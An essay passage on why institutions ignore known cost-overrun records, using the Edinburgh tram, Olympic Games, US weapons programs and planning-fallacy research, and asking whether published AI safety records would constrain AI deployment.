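# Why institutions ignore known forecasting failures, and whether published safety records would constrain AI deployment

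## Base rates, reference classes and safety records

Large public projects usually cost more than their sponsors forecast, and researchers have recorded the gap for decades in railways, bridges, weapons and Olympic Games. Because most of the errors run in the same direction, a planner can correct a new estimate by adding the typical overrun of similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who has compiled much of the data, calls this reference class forecasting, and the British government adopted a version of it for transport projects in 2004. Sponsors still approve estimates that the record shows to be too low. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now publish records of how their models have behaved and what risks they may pose, but it is unclear whether these records will restrain the companies any better than records of overruns have restrained project sponsors.

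### The Edinburgh tram

In December 2007 the City of Edinburgh Council voted to build a tram line from the airport through the city centre to Newhaven. TIE, the council's company for delivering transport projects, put the cost at £498m, including £49m for risk. The available funding was £545m, of which the Scottish government had promised £500m. The council had to find the rest and pay for any excess.

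The line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and ended at York Place in the city centre. The council reported a cost of £776.7m. A public inquiry under the former judge Lord Hardie then added items that the council had left out or charged to other budgets. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Consequences* lists them, among them £25.7m for borrowing and £4.8m for a pension deficit that TIE left behind. The inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* gives £835.7m as the best estimate of the total. The missing stretch to Newhaven opened in 2023 and cost £207m, according to STV News' *Trams cost 'underestimated by £231m' amid 'litany of failures'*. That brings the cost of the whole line to more than £1bn.

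Edinburgh had an early warning that Line 2, a proposed route from the city centre to the airport and beyond, would probably cost more than TIE had estimated. In October 2004 a committee of the Scottish Parliament hired the engineering firm Arup to check TIE's figures. TIE had added 25% for contingencies and optimism to a base cost of £255m, giving about £320m. Arup adjusted the same base cost using the overruns of finished rail projects, which the UK Department for Transport had published two months earlier. This gave £357m for an even chance of staying within budget and £400m for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably low because the plans were still at an early stage. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the review as the first practical use of his method.

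The £400m figure is comparable with TIE's £320m but not with the final £835.7m, because Line 2 is not the line that the council approved. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Introduction and Overview* explains that the planners later redrew the phases, and that the airport-to-Newhaven route combined most of Line 2 with part of Line 1.

TIE's staff had built their estimate from the parts of the project: track, vehicles, and everything they could imagine going wrong. Forecasting from the details of the case at hand is called the inside view. Arup thought TIE had prepared its figures rigorously but judged them too low after comparing them with what had happened elsewhere. Forecasting from the results of comparable past cases is called the outside view, and the set of past cases is the reference class. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in that set. Among the rail projects behind the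 2004 figures, one in five overran its budget by more than 57%, so the base rate for an overrun of that size is 20%.

Cost overrun itself needs a definition, since the same tram can yield several percentages. A University of Oxford team, advising on the tram's later extension, used the standard formula:

cost overrun = (final cost ÷ estimated cost) − 1

The Edinburgh tram's cost overrun is 53% if measured from the £545m budget to the inquiry's best estimate of £835.7m. Measuring from TIE's £498m forecast instead gives 68%, and using the council's reported cost of £776.7m with the full budget gives 43%. All three figures include inflation and compare the cost of a shortened line with the budget or forecast for a longer one. Overruns are usually measured from the budget at the decision to proceed, with inflation removed. On that basis, *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and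 Budzier, 2018) gives 52%. The closeness to 53% is largely luck, because they wrote before the inquiry had settled on £835.7m.

### From past errors to an uplift

In reference class forecasting, a forecaster chooses a class of past projects, establishes the distribution of their errors, and places the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. The choice of class can decide the result. In a draft business case of 2005, TIE described the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category from a 2002 review by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that this category contained three road schemes. Its uplift, the percentage added to an estimate to correct for the usual overrun, was 44%. Mott MacDonald's "non-standard" category, where Flyvbjerg thought the tram belonged, had an uplift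 of 66%. The 2004 guidance, which used a class of 46 rail projects, gave 57% for an 80% chance of staying within budget. TIE's funding at the time exceeded its base cost by 54%, which was enough to cover the road uplift but neither of the more suitable ones.

The forecaster builds the distribution by calculating the overrun of every project in the class and sorting them from best to worst. Of the 172 finished road projects behind the 2004 guidance, 40% overran by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. An average would hide how much further out the bad cases are than the good ones. In a later set of 63 light-rail projects, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that about 6% had overrun by 143% or more. Edinburgh's 52% overrun looks ordinary beside those. In the 2004 rail class, it was worse than half of the projects and better than the worst fifth.

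Optimism can return when forecasters place the new project within its reference class. The default is to treat it as a typical member of the class, and to depart from that only on evidence, such as a documented history of the same team beating the average. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that he had never come across a case in which such an adjustment proved justified. TIE cut its uplift from 44% to 24% based on staff's own judgement of how well they had dealt with the risks they were responsible for. By 2007 it had dropped the uplift altogether and relied on its own risk analysis.

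Reference class forecasting moves a planner's best guess toward the average of the class and widens the range around it, but it can't predict specific problems, such as a water main in an unexpected place. It is weakest where there are few precedents, as Flyvbjerg concedes for unfamiliar technologies. How much it improves real budgets is a separate empirical question.

The right uplift depends on the chance of overrun that the funder will accept, and a lower chance requires a larger uplift. The last column below applies the rail uplifts to £449m, TIE's 2007 estimate for the airport-to-Newhaven line before any allowance for risk.

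| Accepted chance of overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail | Tram estimate with rail uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | £629m |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | £705m |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | £754m |

The true figures would be a little lower, since the 2004 guidance lets the uplift shrink in proportion to the money already spent. But even the lowest figure in the table is £84m more than the £545m the council had.

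Flyvbjerg reserves the 50% row for funders with many projects, who can offset an overrun on one with savings on another. Edinburgh had no other project whose savings could offset an overrun on the tram, which was the council's largest capital project in living memory. This supports using one of the lower rows. In 2005 TIE had claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within its funding, while the rail data implied at least a 20% chance of overrun.

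### Known, believed, binding

The evidence that would have corrected Edinburgh's budget was public. Using it required a table and a multiplication. The table was three years old by the time of the vote, and the research behind it was older still. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts and found none that used a reference class. People tend to explain this by ignorance or dishonesty, but both explanations conflate three questions: whether the people deciding know the record, whether they believe it applies to their own case, and whether anybody can make them act on it.

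A record can be public for years without reaching the people who vote on a project, as happened with the Edinburgh trams. TIE's risk manager knew that the 2004 guidance required firm evidence before anyone reduced an optimism-bias uplift and that the older Treasury guidance did not. TIE used the older material, and the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* records no explanation for that. The councillors who voted relied on assurances from officials, who relied on TIE. Hardie argues in *The Inquiry Report* that if the councillors had known of a £776m bill, the benefit-cost ratio would have been 0.73 and the council could not have justified going ahead.

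TIE's staff accepted that trams elsewhere had overrun. They had studied those schemes and planned to avoid the same troubles by finishing the design and moving the underground pipes before fixing a construction price. With this plan, TIE expected optimism bias, the sincere underestimation of cost, time or risk, to fall to nearly nothing by the time it signed the contract. By the end of 2007 both the design and the pipe works were late, yet TIE still allowed only 15% for risk and, based on its own simulation, put the chance of exceeding that at one in ten. Based on the record of past rail projects, it would have needed to allow 68% to bring the chance down to that level. Three years earlier, when Arup delivered its review, TIE had opened its *Response to letter of 26 October* (2004) by welcoming the verdict that its case was "reasonable and robust".

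It is hard to say how much of this disbelief was honest error and how much was deceit, because it was also convenient. The risk manager told the inquiry that a "non-standard" allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system" or alarm the funders. Hardie had the impression that TIE did not want to allow for optimism because of the effect on the estimate.

Transport Scotland, the government's transport agency and a funder of the project, objected that a 12% risk allowance looked optimistic for a rail project. TIE answered that its procurement strategy gave it a different risk profile. The business case went ahead with no uplift, and TIE wrote in it that Transport Scotland had agreed, which the inquiry concluded was misleading. Early in 2008, as the contractors raised their price, TIE lowered the risk allowance to keep the total roughly level, though the allowance should have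 limited the budget. It also switched from an allowance with a 90% chance of being sufficient (P90) to one with an 80% chance, without drawing the council's attention to the change. One member of the risk team had advised against the switch because it would be a hassle to explain, and suggested instead "manipulating the current information to an acceptable P90 figure".

The official guidance was also lenient. In 2006 it allowed an uplift of only 6% for rail projects at a late stage, on top of the average result of the sponsor's own risk analysis. Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculated that this would have given the tram and its planned branch line a risk allowance of £72.6m, compared with TIE's £51.6m. The larger allowance would have helped but would still have been far too small.

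Edinburgh is a useful case because it was fairly typical. Flyvbjerg and Budzier judged TIE's treatment of risk to be broadly similar to that of comparable projects at the time. (Flyvbjerg co-wrote the 2004 guidance, so much of the expert evidence on the tram comes from the method's leading advocate.) Hardie thought that full knowledge of the risk might have led the council to tighten its checks, renegotiate or build less, but he called this speculation. The distinction between the three questions matters for remedies because publishing a record can inform people who don't know the risk, but it does little to persuade a sponsor who thinks the project is an exception, and nothing where no one has the power to refuse.

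### Safety records of AI systems

An AI system's safety record is the published evidence of how that system, or its developer's earlier systems, behaved, including how earlier forecasts of risk turned out. It covers test results from before release, reports from outside evaluators and accounts of incidents after release. The comparison of forecasts with outcomes is the part that corresponds to the overrun data. A test score describes one model at one time, so getting a base rate requires comparing what developers predicted about a series of models with how those models behaved.

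The same three questions apply to AI deployment because the decision is similar. A developer that wants to release a model usually assembles much of the evidence about it and proposes the comparison with earlier models, as TIE did with its tram and its three road schemes. A warning deep in a technical document may never reach the customers, insurers or officials who could act on it. A developer may know that its last forecast was too low but believe that the new model is different. It may have better reason to believe this than TIE had, since successive models can differ far more than successive tramways do. If the developer alone decides on release, publishing a safety record does not by itself oblige it to hold a model back.

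Forecasts of AI catastrophe are harder to check than forecasts of construction costs. When a tram line runs over budget, anyone can compare the final cost with the budget. If a model is forecast to be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, years without one do little to confirm the forecast, because they would be the most likely outcome even if the risk were ten times higher than forecast.

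## How far Olympics, weapons and infrastructure overrun their forecasts

Edinburgh's overrun looks small next to those of Olympic hosts, who have typically paid more than twice what they bid. Auditors have long records on American weapons, but these are hard to reduce to one percentage because they mostly track how estimates change from one year to the next. There is also a lot of data on railways, roads and dams, and researchers have disagreed for years about what it proves.

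### The Olympic Games

A city bidding for the Games submits a cost estimate to the International Olympic Committee (IOC) in its candidature file. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) compared those estimates with what the hosts later reported spending. It removed inflation from the final costs and calculated each overrun in the host's own currency. The comparison covers 23 of the 34 Games from 1960 to 2024, because the other 11 lacked a usable pair of figures.

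All 23 Olympic Games in the sample cost more than the bid. The mean overrun was 159% and the median 118%. Thirteen hosts spent more than twice their budgets, and the worst, Montreal in 1976, spent over eight times its forecast. Beijing in 2008 and Pyeongchang in 2018 had the smallest overruns, at 2% each. A slightly different price index could put either of those two on budget, so the claim that every Games overran is much less robust than the median.

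Hosts usually set aside 10 to 15% for contingencies, but only three of the 23 Games would have stayed within a 15% reserve. *Regression to the tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2021) reports that London's bid for the 2012 Games included a reserve of 4.3% and Beijing's bid for 2022 included 9.1%. The IOC described Beijing's figure as in line with the level of risk. London overran by 76% and Beijing by 149%.

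A new host that used the 23 Games as its reference class would have to raise its budget by 118% for an even chance of staying within it, and by 273% for an 80% chance. These uplifts are about three and five times the corresponding ones for rail in the British guidance of 2004. Hosts have no such margin in their budgets, although they must guarantee to cover any overrun.

These figures include the organising committee's running costs and the construction of venues, athletes' villages and media centres, but exclude roads, railways, airports and hotels, which often cost more than the Games themselves.

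The final costs come mostly from official accounts, and hosts have reasons and opportunities to keep the reported totals low. Tokyo's official report put the cost of its Games at $13.7bn. The economist Andrew Zimbalist and two colleagues added items the organisers had left out, such as land and the city government's own spending, and estimated the cost at $19.2bn to $33.4bn. The upper figure includes transport works and a weather satellite, so it is not comparable with the Oxford numbers, but even the lower one is 40% above the official cost. Rio de Janeiro had still not submitted final accounts eight years after its Games.

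A host can also make an overrun look smaller by revising the budget. Two years after London won its bid, the organisers roughly doubled the budget. The final cost was slightly below the new figure, and they announced that the Games had come in under budget, which the BBC and others repeated. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors call this deliberate misinformation. Whatever the intent, a reader who knew only the second budget would have seen a small saving instead of a 76% overrun against the bid.

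Budzier and Flyvbjerg finished their study in July 2024, so their figures for the most recent and upcoming Games are estimates. They put Paris 2024 at $8.7bn, an overrun of 115%, based on a budget from January of that year, when preparations were more than 80% complete. Paris had promised frugal Games and built only an aquatics centre and the athletes' village from scratch. Milan-Cortina 2026 stood at $2.6bn, 78% over its bid.

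Los Angeles 2028 looked better. Its organisers had raised their budget from $5.3bn to $6.8bn, but only the new figure allowed for inflation. On a like-for-like basis, the budget had fallen by 5%. Los Angeles would be the first host on record to finish under budget if its organisers kept to that figure and American construction prices rose no faster than the forecast 2.6% a year. Budzier and Flyvbjerg doubt both conditions. An Olympic budget estimate made four years before the Games deserves little weight.

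### American weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for the US Congress. Its 24th annual report on the Department of Defense's most expensive weapons, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), covers 104 programs. The department plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on them, not counting upkeep or classified work.

The average major weapons program now expects to take just over 12 years from its start to its first usable capability, when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. GAO thinks the true average will be longer. The average excludes six programs that have no current date for that milestone. Eight others postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without moving the final date, which leaves less time for the remaining steps. The Navy's Columbia-class submarine program has postponed its date by six months, but its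 first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract.

Costs rose by $51.8bn in a year, after inflation, among major weapons programs that GAO had also assessed the year before. Of the 72 programs with cost data, 46 reported an increase and 16 a decrease. The previous report, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), found a rise of $49.3bn across 30 programs. Sentinel, a missile program, accounted for 73% of that rise.

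A rise of about $50bn is roughly 2% of the whole portfolio. At that annual rate, a program's cost would grow by almost 30% over the 12 years it takes to deliver anything.

Annual growth differs from cost overrun because it combines forecasting errors with changes in what the department decides to buy. Part of the latest increase came from adding aircraft carriers to the order. The cost of the Army's M-10 Booker programme, for an armoured combat vehicle, fell 62% because the Army cancelled it. The yearly total can therefore overstate or understate forecasting errors.

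The Pentagon completed the original development of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250bn over its planned cost, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). In April 2026 the Space Force terminated a new ground control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7bn. GAO picked these cases to illustrate waste, so they are weak evidence about the typical program.

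Budzier and Flyvbjerg's comparison with other kinds of project gives a more useful typical figure. It includes 132 defence projects from a database that Oxford researchers maintain. These projects had a mean cost overrun of 49%, yet almost half finished on or under budget, so defence ministries evidently can forecast a project's cost and often do. The mean is high because some of the other projects had very large overruns.

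### Railways, roads and dams

In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester studied 2,062 public investments in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. They compared each project's final construction cost with its budget at the decision to build, and its benefits in the first year of use with the forecast. They measured benefits by whatever the planners had chosen to count, such as railway passengers.

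The table gives their averages by project type. The last column divides the actual benefit by the actual cost, each as a share of its forecast. The result is rough, because only 327 projects had data on both benefit and cost, and the two averages come from partly different sets of projects.

| Project type | Projects with cost data | Mean cost overrun | Mean benefit shortfall | Benefit per unit of cost, as a share of forecast |
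|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 11% | 45% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 34% | 47% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 19% | 60% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 6% | 69% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 1% | 73% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 4% | 73% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | 4% | 77% |

Six bus projects are too few to generalise from. The paper gives the overrun for dams as 85% in its text but 96% in its table. Flyvbjerg and Bester also write that planners overestimate benefit-cost ratios by between 50 and 200%, depending on the type of project, but their own averages imply an overestimate of about 29% for roads and a little over 110% for rail.

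The average rail line cost 40% more than its sponsors had forecast and carried a third fewer passengers, so its benefit per unit of money was less than half the figure used to justify it. A city that corrected only the cost estimate would still overvalue the line.

Flyvbjerg and Bester found that unexpected benefits made up for cost overruns in only about one project in five. They also found that the losses from the many failures outweighed the gains from the few great successes. Their results contradict Albert Hirschman's 1967 argument that planners underestimate a project's benefits as well as its difficulties, so that the mistakes roughly cancel out. Some projects do fit Hirschman's description, such as the Great Belt bridge in Denmark, which cost 45% more than forecast but made a profit because its benefits exceeded the forecast by 90%.

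### Fat tails

The average overrun for a type of project can mislead even when the data are good, because a handful of extreme cases can account for much of the average. Overruns have a fat tail, meaning that such cases are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. The Oxford database shows the effect because it records both the mean overrun and how often each type of project meets its budget.

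| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | On or under budget | Over budget by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Defence | 132 | 49% | 49% | 18% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
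| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

Rail projects exceed their budgets more often than IT projects, and are more likely to exceed them by over 50%. But the mean overrun is twice as high in IT, because most IT projects come in on budget while the few that don't can cost many times their estimates. Solar power projects rarely have extreme overruns, and their forecasts are close to right on average.

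Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 3 for a bell curve. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, it is 724 for cost overruns and 6.5 for benefits. Among the Olympics, Montreal alone raises the mean overrun from 134% for the other 22 Games to 159%, but barely changes the median.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn tried to describe the Olympic tail mathematically, using the 19 Games for which they then had data. One distribution that fits is a power law. If *X* is the final cost divided by the estimate, the chance of exceeding a large value *x* falls off as

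P(*X* > *x*) ∝ *x*^(−α)

A smaller α means a fatter tail. The paper estimated α at between 1.2 and 1.7, a range in which the distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance. The average of a few dozen Games can therefore be far from the true average, and one new extreme overrun can shift it substantially. The paper's estimates of the true mean overrun range from 172% to 746%. Its abstract refers to an infinite mean, but the mean is finite in the fitted models.

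That wide range is a reason for caution about the power law. The lognormal distribution, which has a finite variance, fits the 19 Games about as well, so the data are not enough to tell which is correct. For a city considering a bid, the choice matters less than it may seem, because even the lognormal gives a 22% chance that the Games will cost at least three times the estimate. In the later set of 23 Games, six did.

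Fat tails also make it hard to tell whether forecasts are improving, since a few years without a disastrous overrun may just be luck.

### The quarrel over the infrastructure data

Much of the research on infrastructure overruns goes back to a 2002 paper by Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl. They studied 258 transport projects worth $90bn. Costs overran in 86% of them, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. They concluded that honest error could not explain why forecasts were too low so often, and that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understatement of costs to win approval, which they call "lying" in the abstract.

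Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the method, analysis and conclusion of research by Flyvbjerg and his colleagues. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied at length in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. All fourteen signatories of the reply had co-written some of the criticised work, and they were as angry as their critics. The two sides traded insults, but they also had real disagreements about the baseline, the sample and the cause of overruns.

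Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui want to measure overruns from the budget at the signing of the construction contract, because an earlier baseline may inflate them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the contract is the right baseline for judging a contractor, but that testing whether politicians knew what they were approving requires the figure those politicians saw. This seems right, and the figure politicians saw is the baseline that matters for whether a known record restrains decisions. However, an overrun measured from the decision to build includes everything the sponsor later chose to add, so it doesn't measure how well anyone managed the construction.

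The critics are right that the 258 projects are not a representative sample of all transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede this and note that they had acknowledged it in the 2002 paper. They included every project with reliable data, and argue that this makes overruns look smaller than they are, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reason to withhold theirs. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui calculated that a sample of 383 would have been large enough, but a bigger sample chosen in the same way would have the same flaw.

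Flyvbjerg's well-known finding that almost nine in ten transport projects exceed their budgets is no longer the best available estimate. He and his colleagues defended it in 2018 and thought the real frequency was probably higher. But in his group's 2023 Oxford database, which is several times larger than the earlier dataset, 71% of rail projects and 58% of road projects exceeded their budgets. Budzier and Flyvbjerg do not discuss the difference, which may reflect a different mix of projects.

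The critics' counter-evidence also has problems. They cited a 2016 report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which concluded that most Australian transport projects finish close to their announced cost. Of 51 projects that Grattan researched by hand, 65% overran, and the average overrun was 52%. In a consultancy's database of 542 projects, only 34% overran, and the average was 24%. But Grattan assumed that the 68% of projects with missing early figures had no early overruns, and it removed 56 extreme cases. With fat-tailed data, removing the extremes removes much of what one is trying to measure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also pointed out that Love himself had earlier studied 58 Australian transport projects and found overruns in 55 of them, even when measuring from the contract.

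The cause of the overruns is the hardest part of the dispute. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui call the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy, and blame changes in project scope and the complexity of construction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that planners know scope changes, bad ground and bad weather occur, so planners who repeatedly underestimate these problems must be showing optimism bias, strategic misrepresentation or both. They also deny having said that only one of the two could be at work.

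Their main statistical argument is that honest errors should fall on both sides of zero. This rules out simple random error, but it does not establish bias. If governments tend to build the projects that look cheapest, they will disproportionately pick those whose costs happened to be underestimated, and the finished projects will overrun even if every forecaster was honest and unbiased. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge this possibility and say it is difficult, sometimes impossible, to correct for, because unbuilt projects have no final cost to compare with the forecast. Interviews provide better evidence of deception, because planners have told researchers that superiors made them revise forecasts until the numbers were good enough to win funding. These interviews show that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes.

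Love, Sing and colleagues (2019), in *The cost performance of transportation projects*, used the records of one public authority in Hong Kong to follow the same projects from approved budget to final account. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, objected to explanations based on the planning fallacy, the tendency to forecast from a best-case plan despite knowing how similar projects went. They attributed the evidence for it to "methodological artifacts".

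Costs exceeded estimates on average both in Flyvbjerg's data and in the two Australian datasets his critics relied on, so a planner who adds nothing to a raw estimate should expect it to be too low. The upper tail of very large overruns is also real, since Grattan's researchers had to delete 56 projects to remove it. The share of projects that overrun is much less certain, and ranges from a third to 95% depending on the baseline and the sample. None of these datasets is enough to determine how much of the gap comes from optimism, deceit or the selection of underestimated projects.

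### Overruns since the record became public

Publishing the record of infrastructure overruns does not seem to have been enough to correct forecasts. Comparisons of forecast and final costs have been public since at least the early 1990s, when a study for the US Department of Transportation and a report by Britain's National Audit Office appeared. Flyvbjerg and Bester tested for improvement over the 86 years of their data and found none.

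That result is weaker evidence about the effect of publicity than it first appears, because Flyvbjerg and Bester's data end in 2013. Few large projects that governments approved after the 2002 study or the 2004 British guidance would have been finished by then. The 2023 Oxford figures are lower, at 34% against 40% for rail and 16% against 24% for roads. The difference could reflect some progress, but it could equally reflect a change in which projects the researchers included.

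American weapons programs have had the most persistent publicity of the three. GAO has listed the Pentagon's weapons buying as a high-risk government activity since 1990 and has made hundreds of recommendations, many of them not carried out. It reported in its 2026 assessment that program outcomes had not improved. The expected time to deliver a first capability rose by 18 months in the 2025 assessment, to almost 12 years, and rose again in 2026. The assessments are poorly suited to tracking cost overruns because the set of programs changes every year, and nobody can know how the programs would have fared without the audits. But after 24 reports, there is no sign of the steady improvement one would expect if publication were effective.

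The Olympics come closest to a fair test because each host makes its forecast at a known date. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that overruns fell until 2008 and have risen since. The IOC began a programme to pass knowledge between hosts around the time of the 2000 Sydney Games, but Budzier and Flyvbjerg conclude that it failed to reduce costs or overruns. The 2008 turning point may not be real. In a 2021 paper with Lunn, they warned that fat tails prevent anyone from reliably establishing trends over time in Olympic data.

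Tokyo, Beijing, Paris and Milan-Cortina all won their Games after the first systematic study of Olympic overruns, by Flyvbjerg and Allison Stewart, appeared in 2012. Tokyo overran by 128%, partly because of the pandemic, and Beijing by 149%. The 2024 estimates for Paris and Milan-Cortina, made before the final accounts, were 115% and 78%. The median for all 23 Games is 118%, so hosts chosen after the study appeared have done about as badly as earlier ones.

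Bid budgets rose until about 2010 and have fallen since, but the cost of the Games has not fallen with them. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suspect that bids fell because the IOC's promises of cheaper Games put pressure on bidders to quote less, and because bidders were optimistic about inflation and the reuse of venues. Zimbalist has documented the IOC pressing Tokyo's organisers to publish budgets below what experts were forecasting. If this explanation is right, criticism of Olympic costs led to lower forecasts when past overruns justified higher ones.

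## Why sincere forecasts stay too low

A forecast can be too low even if no one lied. Planners may misjudge their own project even when they know how similar ones turned out, or officials may keep picking projects that look cheap only by chance. The second problem involves no mistake by the forecaster, and a more careful forecaster would not prevent it.

### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late, so it can affect even institutions that have those delays on record.

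Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on Canadian university students. They first asked psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 students who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. They had also predicted how long they would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. That estimate averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of them met it.

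Students who expected to take longer generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, but as a group they expected to finish earlier than they actually did.

A second experiment covered everyday tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs. Students expected their academic tasks to take 5.8 days, but the tasks took 10.7. The students had been 74% certain of meeting their own dates, and 37% did. The researchers told half of the students in advance that they would check the predictions for accuracy, but this made no difference. This suggests that the students were sincere, because students who only wanted to look efficient would have had a reason to predict more carefully.

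Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for the task ahead, 3% were about possible obstacles, and only 1% were about problems with earlier tasks. When asked, most students could remember a late project, but they blamed it on causes that were more temporary, and more specific to that occasion, than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness.

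The fourth experiment tested the obvious remedy of reminding people of their record before they predict. The researchers gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group predicted without any prompt. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out the date they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen.

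| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling past assignments did almost nothing to make students' predictions less optimistic. They reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, then predicted that they would finish the current assignment several days early. Linking the past to the present task removed the overall bias, but on average individual predictions were off by as much as before, because some students were now too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic. That change would help a ministry with hundreds of projects a lot, since its total budget would come out about right, but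 it would help a council with one tram project much less.

The students' memories were also a poor guide. They finished this exercise well before their usual time, so a prediction based on the past would have been far too pessimistic. In the last experiment, other students predicted when participants in the fourth experiment would finish. These observers often cited the person's record, which the participants themselves had almost never done. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days, while the participants had predicted 5.5 and taken 6.8. So an outside reviewer, such as Arup in Edinburgh, is likely to correct optimism but may overshoot.

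Flyvbjerg (2021) accepts that optimism is widespread, but in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* he calls it an open question how far results from simple experiments with students apply to real projects. Institutions, unlike students, have committees, but these may not help. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a later experiment by Buehler and others in which people who estimated times in a group thought more positively than people who did so alone. Those in groups dwelt on their own skill and their team-mates' apparent ability. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them for finishing quickly makes it worse.

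Kahneman had watched experts do the same thing when he belonged to a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to think of comparable teams at the same stage. He said about 40% of them had given up, and he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He thought this team was slightly below average in resources and potential.

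The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the result. Flyvbjerg points out that the expert had made two forecasts of the same thing. He had known the base rate but did not use it until someone asked the right question. Kahneman later wrote that the team should have quit, and that the bad news had not seemed real to them.

This is one anecdote, told by a man whose theory it illustrates. It is still a clear example of a known record failing to change a decision, because nobody on the team needed to convince outside funders of a low forecast, and they heard the evidence from a colleague they trusted.

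### Uniqueness bias

The most common reason people give for rejecting a base rate they know is that their own project is different. Flyvbjerg calls the tendency to see one's project as more unusual than it is "uniqueness bias". Project managers learn it as part of the job. The Project Management Institute, the largest professional body in the field, defines a project as a temporary effort to create a "unique product, service, or result". In 2000 the British Olympic Association made a similar argument, maintaining that host cities differ too much to extrapolate costs from one to another. In 2005 London won the 2012 Games, which then cost more than its bid had estimated.

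Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, tried to measure the effect by asking managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher (95% confidence interval one to nine points). The link with very large overruns, of 76% or more, was stronger. Their model estimated the risk of such an overrun at 1% for projects at the bottom of the scale and 37% for those at the top. They found no significant link with delays or benefits, for which they had less data.

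They then looked for precedents for the 59 projects that managers had rated seven or higher, and found earlier or simultaneous examples of all of them. Five were projects to make banks comply with new regulations, though each bank had done similar work before and every other bank in the country was doing it too. One manager gave the top rating to a warehouse software package that his own company had already installed at almost 1,000 other sites, though never before in the Czech Republic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues consider this typical of how managers mistake something new to them, or new to their country, for something new to the world.

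The finding that managers overuse the word "unique" is convincing, but the link with overruns is harder to interpret. The managers rated their projects after they had ended, so some may have decided a project was unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that their statistics cannot rule this out, though they think it unlikely. A funder could use the rating as an early warning only if managers judge a project unique before the money runs out.

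Managers were also more likely to call a project unique if it was technically complex, had many unknowns or had shifting requirements. Some may have used the word to mean "difficult". Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that those features did not help predict extreme overruns once they accounted for the uniqueness rating. Their stronger claim, that perceived and actual uniqueness are unrelated, does not follow from their data. None of the projects they checked was unique by their test, so they had no unique projects to compare with the rest.

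### The reference class problem

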